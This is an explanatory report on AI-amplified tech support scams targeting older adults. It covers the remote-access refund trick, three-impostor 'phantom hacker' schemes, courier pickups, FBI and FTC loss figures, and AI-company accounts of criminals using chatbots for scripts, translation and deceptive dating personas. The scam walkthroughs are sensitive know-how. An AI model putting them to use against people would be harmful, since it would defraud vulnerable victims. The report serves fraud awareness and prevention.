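# AI-amplified tech support scams and how genuine support agents can prove who they are

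## What is a tech support scam, and how does it take the victim's money?

In a tech support scam, someone poses as technical or customer support to get money, data or control of a device. The impostor usually uses the name of a company the victim already deals with, often Microsoft, and offers to repair a fault that does not exist. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers online crime reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), ranks tech and customer support fraud third by money lost, at about $2.1 billion. People aged 60 and over lost about half of that.

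Tech support scams are older than the current generation of AI, and people with telephones can run them from start to finish. Criminals can now also use voice cloning, which makes synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, and conversational agents, which are AI systems that hold a conversation and act on what they hear. Honest companies are also putting conversational agents on their support lines, so a customer who hears a synthetic voice offering help needs some way to tell who is behind it. It is hard to work out how customers could do that without knowing how the scam works when people run it.

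### From the warning to the payment

The criminal first has to get the victim on the phone. IC3's *Tech Support Fraud* lists five routes. One is a cold call from a stranger reporting a virus. In the other four, the victim places the call after seeing a pop-up warning, a seemingly frozen screen showing a phone number, an alarming email, or a paid advert that puts a fake support number near the top of the search results. Victims who call for help probably think of the conversation as one they started, so the usual advice about strangers who call may not seem to apply.

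The email version often needs no virus. According to the FBI's *Scammers Using Computer-Technical Support Impersonation Scams to Target Victims*, the message announces that a subscription will renew within a day or so, typically for $300 to $500, and gives a number to call for a refund. The victim, who never had the subscription, calls to cancel it. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, suggests checking the bank or card statement for the charge and deleting the message if it is not there. It adds that real security warnings never include a phone number to call.

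Once the two are talking, the impostor confirms that there is a problem and asks for remote access to the computer to investigate. The impostor then pretends to run a scan and claims to have found viruses, expired licences or signs of a hacker. The FBI has also seen criminals run a small program that imitates a service screen, asks for the victim's name and bank, and pauses as if processing something. Ordinary users have little better evidence than what appears on their own screen, and by this stage the impostor can affect what appears there.

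The scammer then demands money. In the simplest version, this is a fee for removing the fault, which is how IC3 says the fraud began. Scammers ask for gift cards, wire or bank transfers, payment apps or cryptocurrency because, according to the FTC, these work like cash and the money is hard to get back. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Age of Fraud* (2025), a criminal who has the number from a gift card spends the balance immediately, cryptocurrency payments arrive at once and are typically irreversible, and payment apps often cannot reverse a transfer after the customer has sent it.

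### What remote access software lets the helper do

Remote access software lets someone elsewhere see a computer's screen and, if allowed, control it. Support staff use it every day for honest repairs, and criminals often use the same commercial products. Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users* describes how a session works in Quick Assist, a Microsoft program. The helper signs in with a Microsoft account, gets a security code that soon expires, and gives it to the customer, for instance by phone. The customer types in the code and clicks to allow screen sharing, which lets the helper see the display. To take control, the helper must send a second request, and the customer must click again to allow it. The helper then has the same permissions on the machine as the customer, apart from some system prompts that the customer must still answer.

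So the helper can open anything the customer can. IC3 has received complaints of criminals who downloaded tax records and files containing passwords, and of others who used the victim's computer to send phishing emails to the victim's contacts.

The two clicks establish that the customer agreed, but very little about who the helper is. Quick Assist shows the customer only the helper's first name and last initial. Microsoft therefore advises customers to allow a connection only after they have contacted Microsoft Support or their own IT staff directly. This is good advice, but a victim who has just called the "Microsoft" number on a pop-up believes they have followed it.

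A Quick Assist session uses attended access, meaning that someone at the machine approves each connection. Unattended access lets the helper reconnect later without the owner's approval each time. Remote Help, Microsoft's product for organisations, has both. Microsoft describes the unattended mode as full control without a user present, and recommends the view-only mode unless full control is necessary. It also tells administrators to limit unattended access to one narrow class of Android devices.

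Unattended access lets honest technicians maintain machines that nobody sits at, but in a scam it means that hanging up may not end the intrusion. CISA's *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* (2023), a warning from the US government's cybersecurity agency and two partners, describes criminals who use genuine remote access software to keep long-term access to a machine. Antivirus programs generally do not react to it. A victim who becomes suspicious after the call therefore still has to deal with the software. IC3 advises contacting the bank immediately and changing passwords.

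### The refund trick

Scammers charge a few hundred dollars for a fake repair, but they can take far more through the same remote session with the refund trick. The caller says the company owes the victim $300, perhaps for the earlier repair, and asks the victim to log in to online banking and watch the refund arrive.

Suppose the victim has $4,000 in checking and $35,000 in savings. The caller moves $30,000 from savings to checking while the victim can't see it happen. The FBI has seen criminals lock victims out or black out the screen at about this point. The caller then claims to have refunded $30,000 by mistake instead of $300, and begs or orders the victim to send back the difference.

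| | Checking | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | $4,000 | $35,000 | $39,000 |
| After the caller's hidden transfer | $34,000 | $5,000 | $39,000 |
| After the victim "returns" $29,700 | $4,300 | $5,000 | $9,300 |

No refund came in, and the victim has paid the criminal out of their own savings. The total in the last column shows this, because a real refund would have raised it. But a victim on the phone with a frantic stranger tends to look only at the balance the stranger is talking about. IC3 notes that criminals sometimes repeat the "refund and return" several times with the same victim.

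In a cruder variant, no money moves between accounts. The criminals in a campaign that CISA identified in October 2022 altered the account summary on the victim's screen to show an excess refund. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Sophisticated Tech Support Scam* describes a similar case, in which the caller showed a woman a refund of $3,000 where she expected $300. He pleaded with her to buy $2,700 of gift cards so that he would not lose his job. She grew suspicious when he asked her to read out the numbers, called her bank, and learned that the screen was fake. Calling the bank works less well against a hidden transfer, because the bank's own records really do show an extra $30,000 in the checking account, and the victim has to ask where it came from.

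The money can also come from a loan. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Polly Fehler (2022), a retired nurse and Air Force officer from South Carolina, describes calling the number on a pop-up on 13 April 2021 and paying a reassuring man from "Microsoft" $299 for two years of protection. On 14 June he called back to check that the program was working, offered her a refund plus $100 for her trouble, and took full control of her laptop for a "test". Her checking account then showed $26,000, which was $20,000 too much. He became furious and threatened her with a lawsuit and ruined credit. On his instructions, she wired $20,000 to Vietnam and told her bank that she knew the recipient. The bank later found that the $20,000 had come from her own home equity line of credit, which she had never applied to use. She sold her retirement account to avoid losing the house.

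Two months passed between Fehler's $299 payment and the $20,000. The first payment gave the caller a customer who trusted him, and that trust was worth much more to him than the $299.

The FDIC OIG's *Chinese National and Ringleader Sentenced to 12.5 Years* describes a ring that used this trick to take more than $27 million from over 2,000 older victims between 2021 and 2023, an average of roughly $13,500 each. Call centres in India handled the conversations. Many victims sent cash by express mail to shops in the United States, where ring members used fake IDs to collect it. The ringleader kept more than 18 percent and sent the rest abroad as cryptocurrency.

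### The second and third impostor

The refund trick relies on confusing the victim about an account balance, and it usually takes only part of their money. A longer version of the scam tries to take all of it. The FBI's *"Phantom Hacker" Scams Target Senior Citizens* divides this version into three phases, each with a different impostor.

The first of three impostors is the familiar tech support caller, who gets remote access and asks the victim to open their financial accounts, supposedly to check for unauthorised charges but really to see which account holds the most. This caller then tells the victim to expect a call from that institution's fraud department. The second impostor makes that call, says a foreign hacker has got into the accounts, and tells the victim to move the money to a "safe" account, for example at the Federal Reserve. The victim may send several payments over days or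 months, and the caller tells them not to reveal the real reason for the payments to anyone. The third impostor poses as a government employee. If the victim has doubts, they may receive a letter on official-looking letterhead.

The impostors make each other more believable. When the "bank" calls as promised, the call seems to confirm the first story, because two apparently separate institutions now agree. The order to keep the matter secret cuts the victim off from people who might disagree, such as a bank clerk or a daughter. The victim also moves the money personally, so the bank sees its real customer, properly logged in or standing at the counter, asking for a withdrawal.

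Some criminals now send a courier to collect the money instead of moving it through the banking system. An FBI notice describes callers who tell victims to turn their savings into cash, gold or silver, then arrange a pickup at the victim's home or in a public place. The caller may give the victim a passcode for checking the courier, such as the serial number of a dollar bill. In 2025 the FBI counted about 725 complaints of gold courier scams, with losses of $311.8 million, or around $430,000 per complaint. By June 2026 the FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) listed tech support fraud as one of many scams that use in-person collection.

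### One case, June to October 2024

FBI Special Agent Barbadoro (2024) described one such case to a federal court in Massachusetts in *Affidavit of Special Agent Christopher Barbadoro*. The details below are allegations he made to obtain a criminal charge, based partly on the victim's account and partly on what agents saw. In his account, people carry out every step of the scam, with no sign of AI.

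In June 2024 a 75-year-old man in Berkshire County saw a pop-up claiming that his computer had frozen. He called the number on it, thinking it was Microsoft's. The person who answered failed to fix the problem and transferred him to "Sam Wilson", who said he was a federal agent with the Treasury Department. Wilson offered to confirm the man's name and address, but got the address wrong and read out others until the man recognised his own. Wilson then said he could see that the man's name was linked to money laundering, with houses bought in his name in the United States and Russia.

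Wilson promised to speak to a judge. He told the man to withdraw his savings in instalments in the meantime and send the cash to the Treasury, which he said would keep it in a lock box until the man's name was clear. About five times between June and September, the man packed cash in a box, wrote his name and address on it, and took it to a car at the kerb. Each time, the driver gave a PIN that Wilson had supplied in advance. The man handed over about $420,000 in all.

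His sister reported it to the FBI on 1 October. Agents asked the man to arrange one more pickup, and Wilson agreed to send a courier for $33,000 on 7 October. An undercover agent posing as the victim took a box of counterfeit cash to the waiting car, where the driver recited the PIN. The agent asked whether this payment would clear him, and the driver said yes. Agents then stopped the car and found a WhatsApp call still open on the driver's phone. The driver first said someone was blackmailing him, then said he had been paid to collect packages for weeks and had seen cash when he opened the first one. The Justice Department charged the driver with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The caller who used the name "Wilson" had still not been identified.

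Courts have convicted people for very similar conduct. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to 24 months in prison* reports the August 2025 sentencing of a courier. The courier's last intended victim, a 63-year-old man in Poway, California, had seen the same pop-up, been through the same chain of transfers, and been told by a "bank" to withdraw everything. He took out $28,000, grew suspicious while waiting for a "US Marshals" pickup, and called the sheriff. The method was still in use this year. In the Justice Department's *Chinese citizen arrested, charged with money laundering and wire fraud conspiracy* (2026), prosecutors allege that a resident of Tonawanda, New York, called the number on a "Microsoft Security" alert on 15 May 2026, gave $20,000 to a supposed tax agent in a coffee shop, and had bought gold five times by 18 June.

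### Authentication and its two directions

The PIN in the Massachusetts case was a kind of authentication, which means proving that someone is who they claim to be. It did show that a driver who knew the number came from Wilson. But Wilson chose the number himself, so it couldn't show the victim whether Wilson came from the Treasury. The exchange about addresses must have felt to the victim like an official checking his identity, but it revealed to a stranger where he lived.

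Genuine support calls also tend to authenticate only the customer. The company asks for a password, personal details or a one-time code, which is a short number that expires quickly and can be used once to confirm a login or payment. The agent usually offers little more than a first name in return. With mutual authentication, the company also proves its identity to the customer. To do so, it needs something an impostor cannot copy or make up, which rules out logos, case numbers, badge numbers and letterheads.

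Digital signatures can help genuine support agents prove who they are. A digital signature is a mathematical proof that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature proves only possession of the secret key, so the customer still needs a trustworthy way to learn which company the public key belongs to.

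## How much do older adults lose, and how far can the figures be trusted?

People aged 60 and over told the FBI that they lost $1.041 billion to tech and customer support fraud in 2025. For 2024, the FBI's figure was $982 million, while the FTC's figure for older adults' tech support losses was about $159 million. Both agencies count only reported losses. Most victims never tell any agency, so the true total is almost certainly higher than either figure, though nobody knows by how much. The figures are still usable with some care about what each agency counts.

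### The FBI's count

IC3 received 47,794 complaints of tech and customer support fraud in 2025, with losses of $2.135 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 21,333 of those complaints. Among older adults, only investment fraud cost more, at $3.5 billion. The table shows the FBI's figures for the last three years and the average calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints, 60 and over | Reported losses, 60 and over | Average per complaint | Reported losses, all ages |
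|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17,696 | $590 million | $33,300 | $925 million |
| 2024 | 16,777 | $982 million | $58,600 | $1,465 million |
| 2025 | 21,333 | $1,041 million | $48,800 | $2,135 million |

Older adults' complaints rose 27% in 2025 but their losses rose only 6%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about a sixth. This could be good news if victims are catching on sooner or people with small losses have become more willing to complain. But the way IC3 collects and sorts complaints could also account for some of the change.

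IC3 does not require people to give their age. Subtracting every age group from the 2025 total leaves about 7,450 tech support complaints, with losses of $382 million, from people who gave none. Losses for all ages rose 46% that year, compared with 6% for older adults. Younger people may have lost much more than before, or more older victims may have skipped the age question, which would move their losses out of the 60-and-over column without changing the total. The FBI's report breaks down the younger age groups only for 2025, so readers can't use it to check which explanation is right. If the people who gave no age resemble those who did, older adults lost about $1.27 billion in 2025, or 59% of the total. The usual figure of about half is therefore probably too low.

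IC3 also assigns each complaint only one crime type, although many of these scams involve several impostors. The Massachusetts man who gave his savings to "Sam Wilson" was a victim of both tech support fraud and government impersonation, but his complaint would count under only one. Older adults' reported losses to government impersonation almost doubled in 2025, from $208 million to $413 million. Combined losses for the two crime types rose 22%, whereas tech support losses alone were nearly flat. Combined complaints rose 41%, so the average loss per complaint still fell, by 13%.

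Two tables in the FBI's report sort older adults' complaints slightly differently. One lists 21,333 tech support complaints, and the other lists 21,334, with $149,200 more in losses. The second table also has one fewer complaint under threats of violence, with exactly $149,200 less in losses, so it looks as if someone moved a single complaint from one crime type to the other. That hardly matters for a total of a billion dollars, but someone has to make the same kind of judgement about every victim who met more than one kind of criminal.

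Some errors push the figures up. People sometimes file more than once, and IC3 tries to remove duplicate losses but may miss some. These errors are probably small compared with the losses that nobody reports.

### How the money left

People of all ages reported losing $2.135 billion to tech support fraud. The 36% of complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for $1.226 billion of that, or 57%. The average loss was about $70,700 in these complaints and $29,800 in the rest.

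The FBI applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that contains "some reference to virtual currency", and the total appears to include the full loss from each. A victim who wired $50,000 and put another $5,000 into a bitcoin machine would probably add $55,000 to the cryptocurrency figure. So $1.226 billion is best read as the total lost in cases that involved cryptocurrency in some way. IC3 labels complaints that mention AI in the same way, which matters for judging how common AI is in these scams.

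The FBI's $312 million figure for gold courier losses probably overlaps with the totals for both tech support and government impersonation scams, because its warning about the couriers covers both. Adding it to the tech support total would therefore count some of the money twice.

The authorities seldom freeze stolen money once it has been sent. In 2025, the IC3 team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted on 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over, of which 360 were tech support scams or bank account takeovers. The team froze about half the money at stake, $32.9 million of $65.4 million. But older adults reported $7.7 billion in losses of all kinds to IC3 that year, so the team's cases covered less than 1% of the money.

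### The FTC's count

The FTC's figures come from Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints made to the FTC or passed on by law enforcement agencies and outside organisations. Every year the FTC reports to Congress on what the database holds about older adults. The latest report, from October 2026, covers all types of fraud in 2025. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) puts the losses reported by people aged 60 and over at just over $3 billion, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and about $600 million in 2020.

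The median loss was about $900, so half of the older adults who reported losing money lost less than that. The average across about 123,000 loss reports was roughly $24,000 because a small group lost far more. According to Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports and 70% of the money. Those 6,769 reports averaged around $310,000, while the rest averaged under $8,000.

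Neither the median nor the average describes a typical victim very well. The median is the better guide to what someone who falls for a scam will probably lose, but the six-figure cases show where the harm is. For most of the 6%, the loss was presumably a large part of their savings.

The large losses have also grown fastest. The FTC (2025), in its previous report to Congress, compared older adults' reports from 2020 and 2024 by size:

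| Size of loss | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

The growth in very large losses is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. If totals had risen only because more people had learned to report, reports of small losses should have risen about as fast as reports of large ones, unless the new willingness to report was mostly among people who had lost a great deal. Inflation and rising wealth push some losses into a higher band, but not enough to more than quadruple the top one.

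The FTC found that older adults' reports of six-figure losses in 2024 often involved investment scams, romance scams, or criminals posing as the FTC itself, banks, the sweepstakes company Publishers Clearing House or Microsoft. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) describes an FTC analysis from August 2025, which found that impostors targeted people's life savings with much the same "safe" account story as in the "phantom hacker" scam. The FTC may therefore record someone who first dealt with a fake technician as the victim of a fake bank.

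The FTC's data show an unusually large age gap for tech support scams. Adjusted for population, older adults were 324% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to one in 2025, or more than four times as likely. Almazora gives no dollar total for these losses, but older adults reported less than $422 million, because tech support scams ranked below investment scams ($1.06 billion), government impostors ($448 million) and business impostors ($422 million). For 2024, a consumer article, *How To Protect Yourself From Fraud as Reports Against Senior Citizens Soar*, gives a second-hand figure of $159 million.

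### Why the two agencies are so far apart

The FBI's $982 million for 2024 is about six times the FTC's $159 million. The FBI's IC3 contributes data to the FTC's database, but the FTC leaves that data out of its figures on older adults because the two agencies collect ages in different ranges. The $159 million therefore excludes IC3's complaints, and the two figures cover largely separate groups of people who complained to different agencies.

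Some victims appear in both the FTC's and the FBI's figures, because a person can complain to both agencies and the FTC sent 680 reports of high losses to the FBI's IC3 in 2025. The overlap is harder to avoid in figures for all ages, because the FTC includes contributors' data in those. The FTC (2026) put losses to impostor scams at $3.5 billion for all ages in 2025, while losses in the FBI's categories for tech support and government impersonation came to $2.9 billion. Adding the two would count an unknown amount of money twice.

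Missing ages explain part of the difference. About 45% of the fraud reports in the FTC's data gave an age in 2024, and about 46% did in 2025. The FTC's figures for older adults leave out older victims who skip the question. IC3 misses far fewer people this way, since about 84% of its tech support complaints in 2025 included an age. If people who skip the question are like those who answer it, missing ages alone would make IC3's total for older adults nearly twice the FTC's. That fits the 2024 totals for all types of crime, in which older adults reported about $4.9 billion to IC3 and $2.4 billion to the FTC.

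Most of the remaining gap, a factor of about three, probably comes from how the agencies sort impostors. IC3's category includes anyone "posing as technical or customer support/service", which would cover a fake Amazon refund desk or bank helpline as well as a fake Microsoft technician. The FTC has separate categories for business impostors, among which fake banks account for the largest losses, and government impostors. It has noted that the line between the two is blurring because many criminals now pose as more than one organisation in a single scam.

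One way to test this is to merge the categories and see whether the gap closes. In 2025 older adults reported losing $1.454 billion to tech support fraud and government impersonation combined, according to IC3. The FTC's figure for losses to government and business impostors is $870 million, and its tech support losses add between zero and $422 million. The FBI's total is therefore between 1.1 and 1.7 times the FTC's, a gap that missing ages could explain. The test is rough because the merged categories do not match exactly, but it suggests that the agencies are recording much the same impostor fraud under different labels.

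The agencies' figures may also differ partly because people with large losses tend to go to the FBI and people with small losses to the FTC, but there is little sign of a strong preference. In 2025, IC3 heard from 12,444 older adults who had lost more than $100,000, nearly twice the FTC's 6,769, though missing ages could also produce a ratio of that size.

The FBI's figure is the better one for the scam as this report describes it, from the first pop-up to the last courier. Its definition is closer, and it leaves out fewer people because of blank answers. The FTC's $159 million looks like a fair count of a narrower category.

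### The losses that nobody reports

The FTC estimates that older adults lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, compared with the $3 billion they reported. It calculated this range by scaling up the reported losses under different assumptions about how much goes unreported. Reported losses would be about 23% of the total at the lower end and about 2.5% at the upper end. For 2024, the range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion.

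The estimate is so wide because it depends almost entirely on the few very large losses. The FTC cites a 2021 study by K. B. Anderson, which found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses. As a simpler illustration than the FTC's own method, suppose this rate applies to every loss. Losses above $100,000 made up about $2.1 billion of the reported $3 billion, and smaller losses made up about $0.9 billion.

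| Assumption | Losses over $100,000 | Smaller losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims report 4.8% of all losses | $43.8 billion | $18.8 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Victims report every loss over $100,000, and 4.8% of the rest | $2.1 billion | $18.8 billion | $20.9 billion |

The estimate varies threefold depending on how often the FTC assumes large losses are reported, and the agency has little evidence for that assumption. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the extent of underreporting "is not well understood", particularly for high losses. The 4.8% reporting rate describes victims of mass-market fraud, most of whom probably lost modest sums. Someone who lost $300 to a fake repair may decide that a complaint is not worth the trouble, but that tells us little about whether someone who lost $300,000 would report it.

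Large losses are probably reported more often than small ones, because banks and relatives notice them and a victim who might recover a life's savings has much more to gain from complaining. In the FTC's 2024 data, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000, against $1,650 for the age group as a whole. But if large losses are often reported only after a relative finds the money missing, older people who live alone, or whose relatives never see their bank statements, may be losing large sums that go unreported.

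Some victims also do not know they have been defrauded. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people they had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware of the fraud. Tech support scams may be easier to recognise afterwards, since the promised refund or "safe" account never appears. But someone who paid $299 for a fake repair has no reason to report it if the computer works afterwards because nothing was wrong with it in the first place.

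## How often do these scams use AI now?

Victims mentioned AI in 574 of the 47,794 complaints about tech and customer support fraud that reached the FBI in 2025, or about 1.2%. Scammers probably used it more often, because they can use it in many ways that victims never see. Cases that police and technology companies documented in 2025 and 2026 suggest that scammers mostly use AI to find targets, write, translate and build fake pages, while people still do nearly all of the talking.

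### The FBI's first count

The FBI's annual report for 2025 was the first to report losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of those losses and tech support scams for about 2%.

| Type of fraud | Complaints that mention AI | Share of that fraud's complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of that fraud's losses |
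|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's section on AI gives examples of forged executive emails, romance scams, fake job applicants and investment clubs, but none of tech support scams. Among complaints that mention AI, total losses are slightly higher for tech support scams than for romance scams.

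IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. Analysts review complaints and apply the labels, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. The label misses complaints from victims who didn't know AI was involved, such as someone who called the number on a pop-up and couldn't tell that a chatbot wrote the warning. It can also include complaints where AI played no part, for instance because the victim mistook a person's stilted voice for a machine or lost money on an "AI trading" programme that didn't use AI. Mistakes about trading programmes would inflate the investment figure much more than the tech support one.

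SecureWorld's *FBI*, a trade article, describes the $893 million as a minimum. That is probably right, but it doesn't follow from the definition, since some of the complaints may involve no AI. The FBI draws a similarly unsupported conclusion about investment fraud. It takes the gap between the $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, but the gap could be just as large if most of those criminals had used no AI.

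If criminals used AI in half of all tech support scams in 2025, only about one affected victim in 42 noticed it and said so. That is easy to believe if AI was writing pop-ups and translating scripts, but harder if synthetic voices were handling the calls, because some victims would presumably have caught an odd pause or an answer that made no sense. The 1.2% is therefore weak evidence against widespread AI callers in 2025, and almost no evidence about AI used for tasks like writing and translation.

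About 8,900 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI appear under none of the crime types in the FBI's breakdown. If they were spread like the rest, tech support would gain about 380, and the share of tech support complaints that mention AI would rise to 2% at most. The average loss in support complaints that mention AI was about $33,900, against $44,700 for all support complaints, so there is no sign that AI made the scam more lucrative. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints about all crimes, compared with 2.2% for everyone. Criminals may have used AI on older people less, or older people may have recognised it less often.

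### The network that targeted Japan

The best-documented support scam involving AI targeted older adults in Japan. Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025) describes most of the case. Criminals in India displayed fake Windows security alerts, mostly in Japanese, that urged people to phone a support line callers believed was Microsoft's.

The Japan Cybercrime Control Center, a non-profit organisation, gave Microsoft identifying details of the pop-ups. Microsoft's analysts combined these with their own data and traced the network behind them. Some people in the network built the pop-ups, and others manipulated search results, found potential victims, supplied technology, processed payments or recruited staff. According to Microsoft, the network used generative AI to identify potential victims, automate pop-up creation and translate for the Japanese market.

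Microsoft alerted the police in India and Japan. On 28 May 2025 India's federal police, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), searched 19 places, arrested six people and closed two call centres. According to the CBI's statement, quoted in Moneylife's *CBI, Japan Police Bust Tech Support Call Centre Scam Targeting Japanese Nationals* (2025), callers convinced victims that their devices were compromised and then directed them to transfer money. The scam affected about 200 people, roughly 90% of them over 50.

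Microsoft does not describe AI speaking to anyone, and it doesn't say whether AI translated only the pop-ups or the calls as well. If AI translated only the pop-ups, the network still needed callers who spoke Japanese, and AI saved it the cost of a translator. If AI also translated the calls, people in India could defraud victims whose language they did not speak, which would be a much bigger change. Microsoft also doesn't explain how it knows that the network used AI, and as a seller of security products it has some interest in stressing the threat. Still, it had unusually good access to the evidence, and the uses it describes are modest.

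Automation probably helps most with the pop-ups. Microsoft says that between May 2024 and the raids it took down about 66,000 malicious domains and web addresses worldwide, drawing partly on the Japanese data. Criminals who lose pages at that rate have to replace them quickly, so a program that writes a new one in seconds is very useful to them.

In April 2024, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Storm-1811 phoned people, posed as IT support, and persuaded them to grant access through Quick Assist. Microsoft saw no AI in these attacks, and its *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) uses them as an example of how risky support scams are without it. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Thwarts $4bn in Fraud Attempts*, reporting on the same publication, describes the calls under the heading "AI Arms Tech Support Scammers", so a count of AI support scams based on headlines would include them.

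### What police find in the call centres

Indian police are still finding scam call centres staffed by people. On 21 September 2026, officers in Delhi raided two floors of a rented building and arrested 11. According to The Hitavada's *Delhi call centre duping US victims of around Rs 100 cr busted* (2026), the gang allegedly planted malware that triggered pop-ups with a toll-free number, and routed the calls to Delhi over the internet. Agents followed set scripts until the victim installed remote access software. Police put the losses at about 1 billion rupees, or around $10 million.

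Nine days later, police in Kolkata arrested 24 people who allegedly posed as support staff from companies such as Amazon and Apple. Prokerala's *Bengal* (2026) reports that officers seized 53 desktop computers and the scripts the callers used. One group talked to the victims and another handled the money. A chatbot may well have drafted those scripts, and a raid would easily miss that.

Other raids on fake support lines fit the same pattern:

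- In August the CBI arrested four people over fake Microsoft support calls from Punjab and Delhi, according to Free Press Journal's *CBI Busts Alleged International Tech-Support Fraud Syndicate* (2026).
- In October police arrested ten people in Jaipur who allegedly offered fake iPhone support and stole banking details, as described in Rediff's *How Jaipur Call Centre Cheated US Citizens* (2026).
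- In November police arrested seven people working from a bungalow in Palghar, where callers allegedly invented viruses and asked for gift cards, according to Rediff's *How Palghar Police Busted A Fake Call Centre Duping US Citizens* (2026).
- Rediff's *Gurugram Police Uncover Major Cyber Fraud Targeting US Citizens* (2026), from 2 December, covers five arrests over pop-ups and fake Apple support.

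The FBI did not mention AI in its account of the 13 joint operations it took part in with Indian police in 2025, which led to about 175 arrests. In one of them, in Noida in December, the CBI arrested six people from a network that had defrauded more than 600 Americans. Victims reported losing over $48.7 million to it, or roughly $80,000 each.

Callers also seem easy to recruit, and a gang that can hire them cheaply has less reason to replace them with software. In a loan scam that police broke up in Hyderabad this month, the organisers allegedly hired unemployed young people from three states and gave them phones and laptops, according to Hindustan Times' *Fake international call centre busted in Hyderabad, 29 arrested* (2026). The numbers elsewhere can be much larger. SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reports that police seized 1,794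 workstations in August from centres whose callers posed as bank officials, brokers and police. Some callers tricked victims into installing remote access tools.

Raids are a biased sample, though, because police find call centres through their premises, staff, phones and neighbours. A scam run on rented servers without human callers would have no call centre to raid. The arrests are good evidence that human call centres remain common, but we can't infer much from them about how rare automated scams are.

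### What the AI companies see

AI companies can see some criminal activity that police can't, because criminals type requests into the companies' systems. But most of the fraud cases these companies have published don't involve tech support scams. Anthropic (2025) described a shop for stolen card data, a romance scam bot and a service selling synthetic identities. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation.

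OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) gives the fullest picture of how a large scam business uses a chatbot. The network, which very likely originated in Cambodia and probably worked in or around the city of Poipet, ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated police. It used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, help create fake personas, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. The network evidently still needed human workers, and its managers also used ChatGPT to draft announcements, translate between staff, and record workers' debts and fines. Some of the workers may have been trafficked.

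In the scams covered by OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), criminals used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. This matters for victims because clumsy English used to be one of the few warning signs an ordinary person could spot in an email about a subscription renewal, and it is becoming less useful.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of AI conducting conversations with users. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired people, mainly for live video calls and social media follows that would reassure suspicious users, and a second model wrote some of these workers' messages.

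It is unclear how far this carries over to tech support. A fake technician never has to appear on video, so the studio's main reason for hiring people would not apply. But the technician has to guide a frightened person through a remote session by voice, and may have to keep up the story for weeks.

In October 2025, Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, described the pattern as "new tools to do the same old job", according to Scripps News. He called it evolution rather than revolution, but added that evolution moves fast in AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that criminals typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

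OpenAI also said that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison makes OpenAI look good and is hard to check, because OpenAI can only count the scams it recognises.

Each company also sees only its own service. Scripps News mentions a group that used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing tool that would run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could see the group adjusting the tool but not using it. Criminals who run a model on their own machines may not be visible to any AI company.

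Even so, the absence of support scams from these reports suggests that support scammers who use these models mostly ask for ordinary things, like a script or a translation. Anthropic says it picks its most notable and novel cases to report, and an AI agent that ran a support scam by itself would surely qualify.

### Is AI already changing this fraud?

Microsoft says that tech support criminals are increasingly using AI to scale up their operations. Complaint figures are compatible with that but don't establish it. Tech support complaints to the FBI fell 4% in 2024 and then rose 33% in 2025. Cheaper pop-ups could explain the rise, but so could hiring more callers or buying more adverts. Complaints about government impersonation rose 87% in 2025, although an even smaller share of them mention AI, and losses to tech support fraud grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

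The evidence that AI has changed these scams is stronger for their language than for their volume. English-speaking countries were the obvious market for call centres in India, and Japanese pensioners were fairly safe from them. The 2025 network suggests that the language barrier is weakening, at least for the written parts of the scam.

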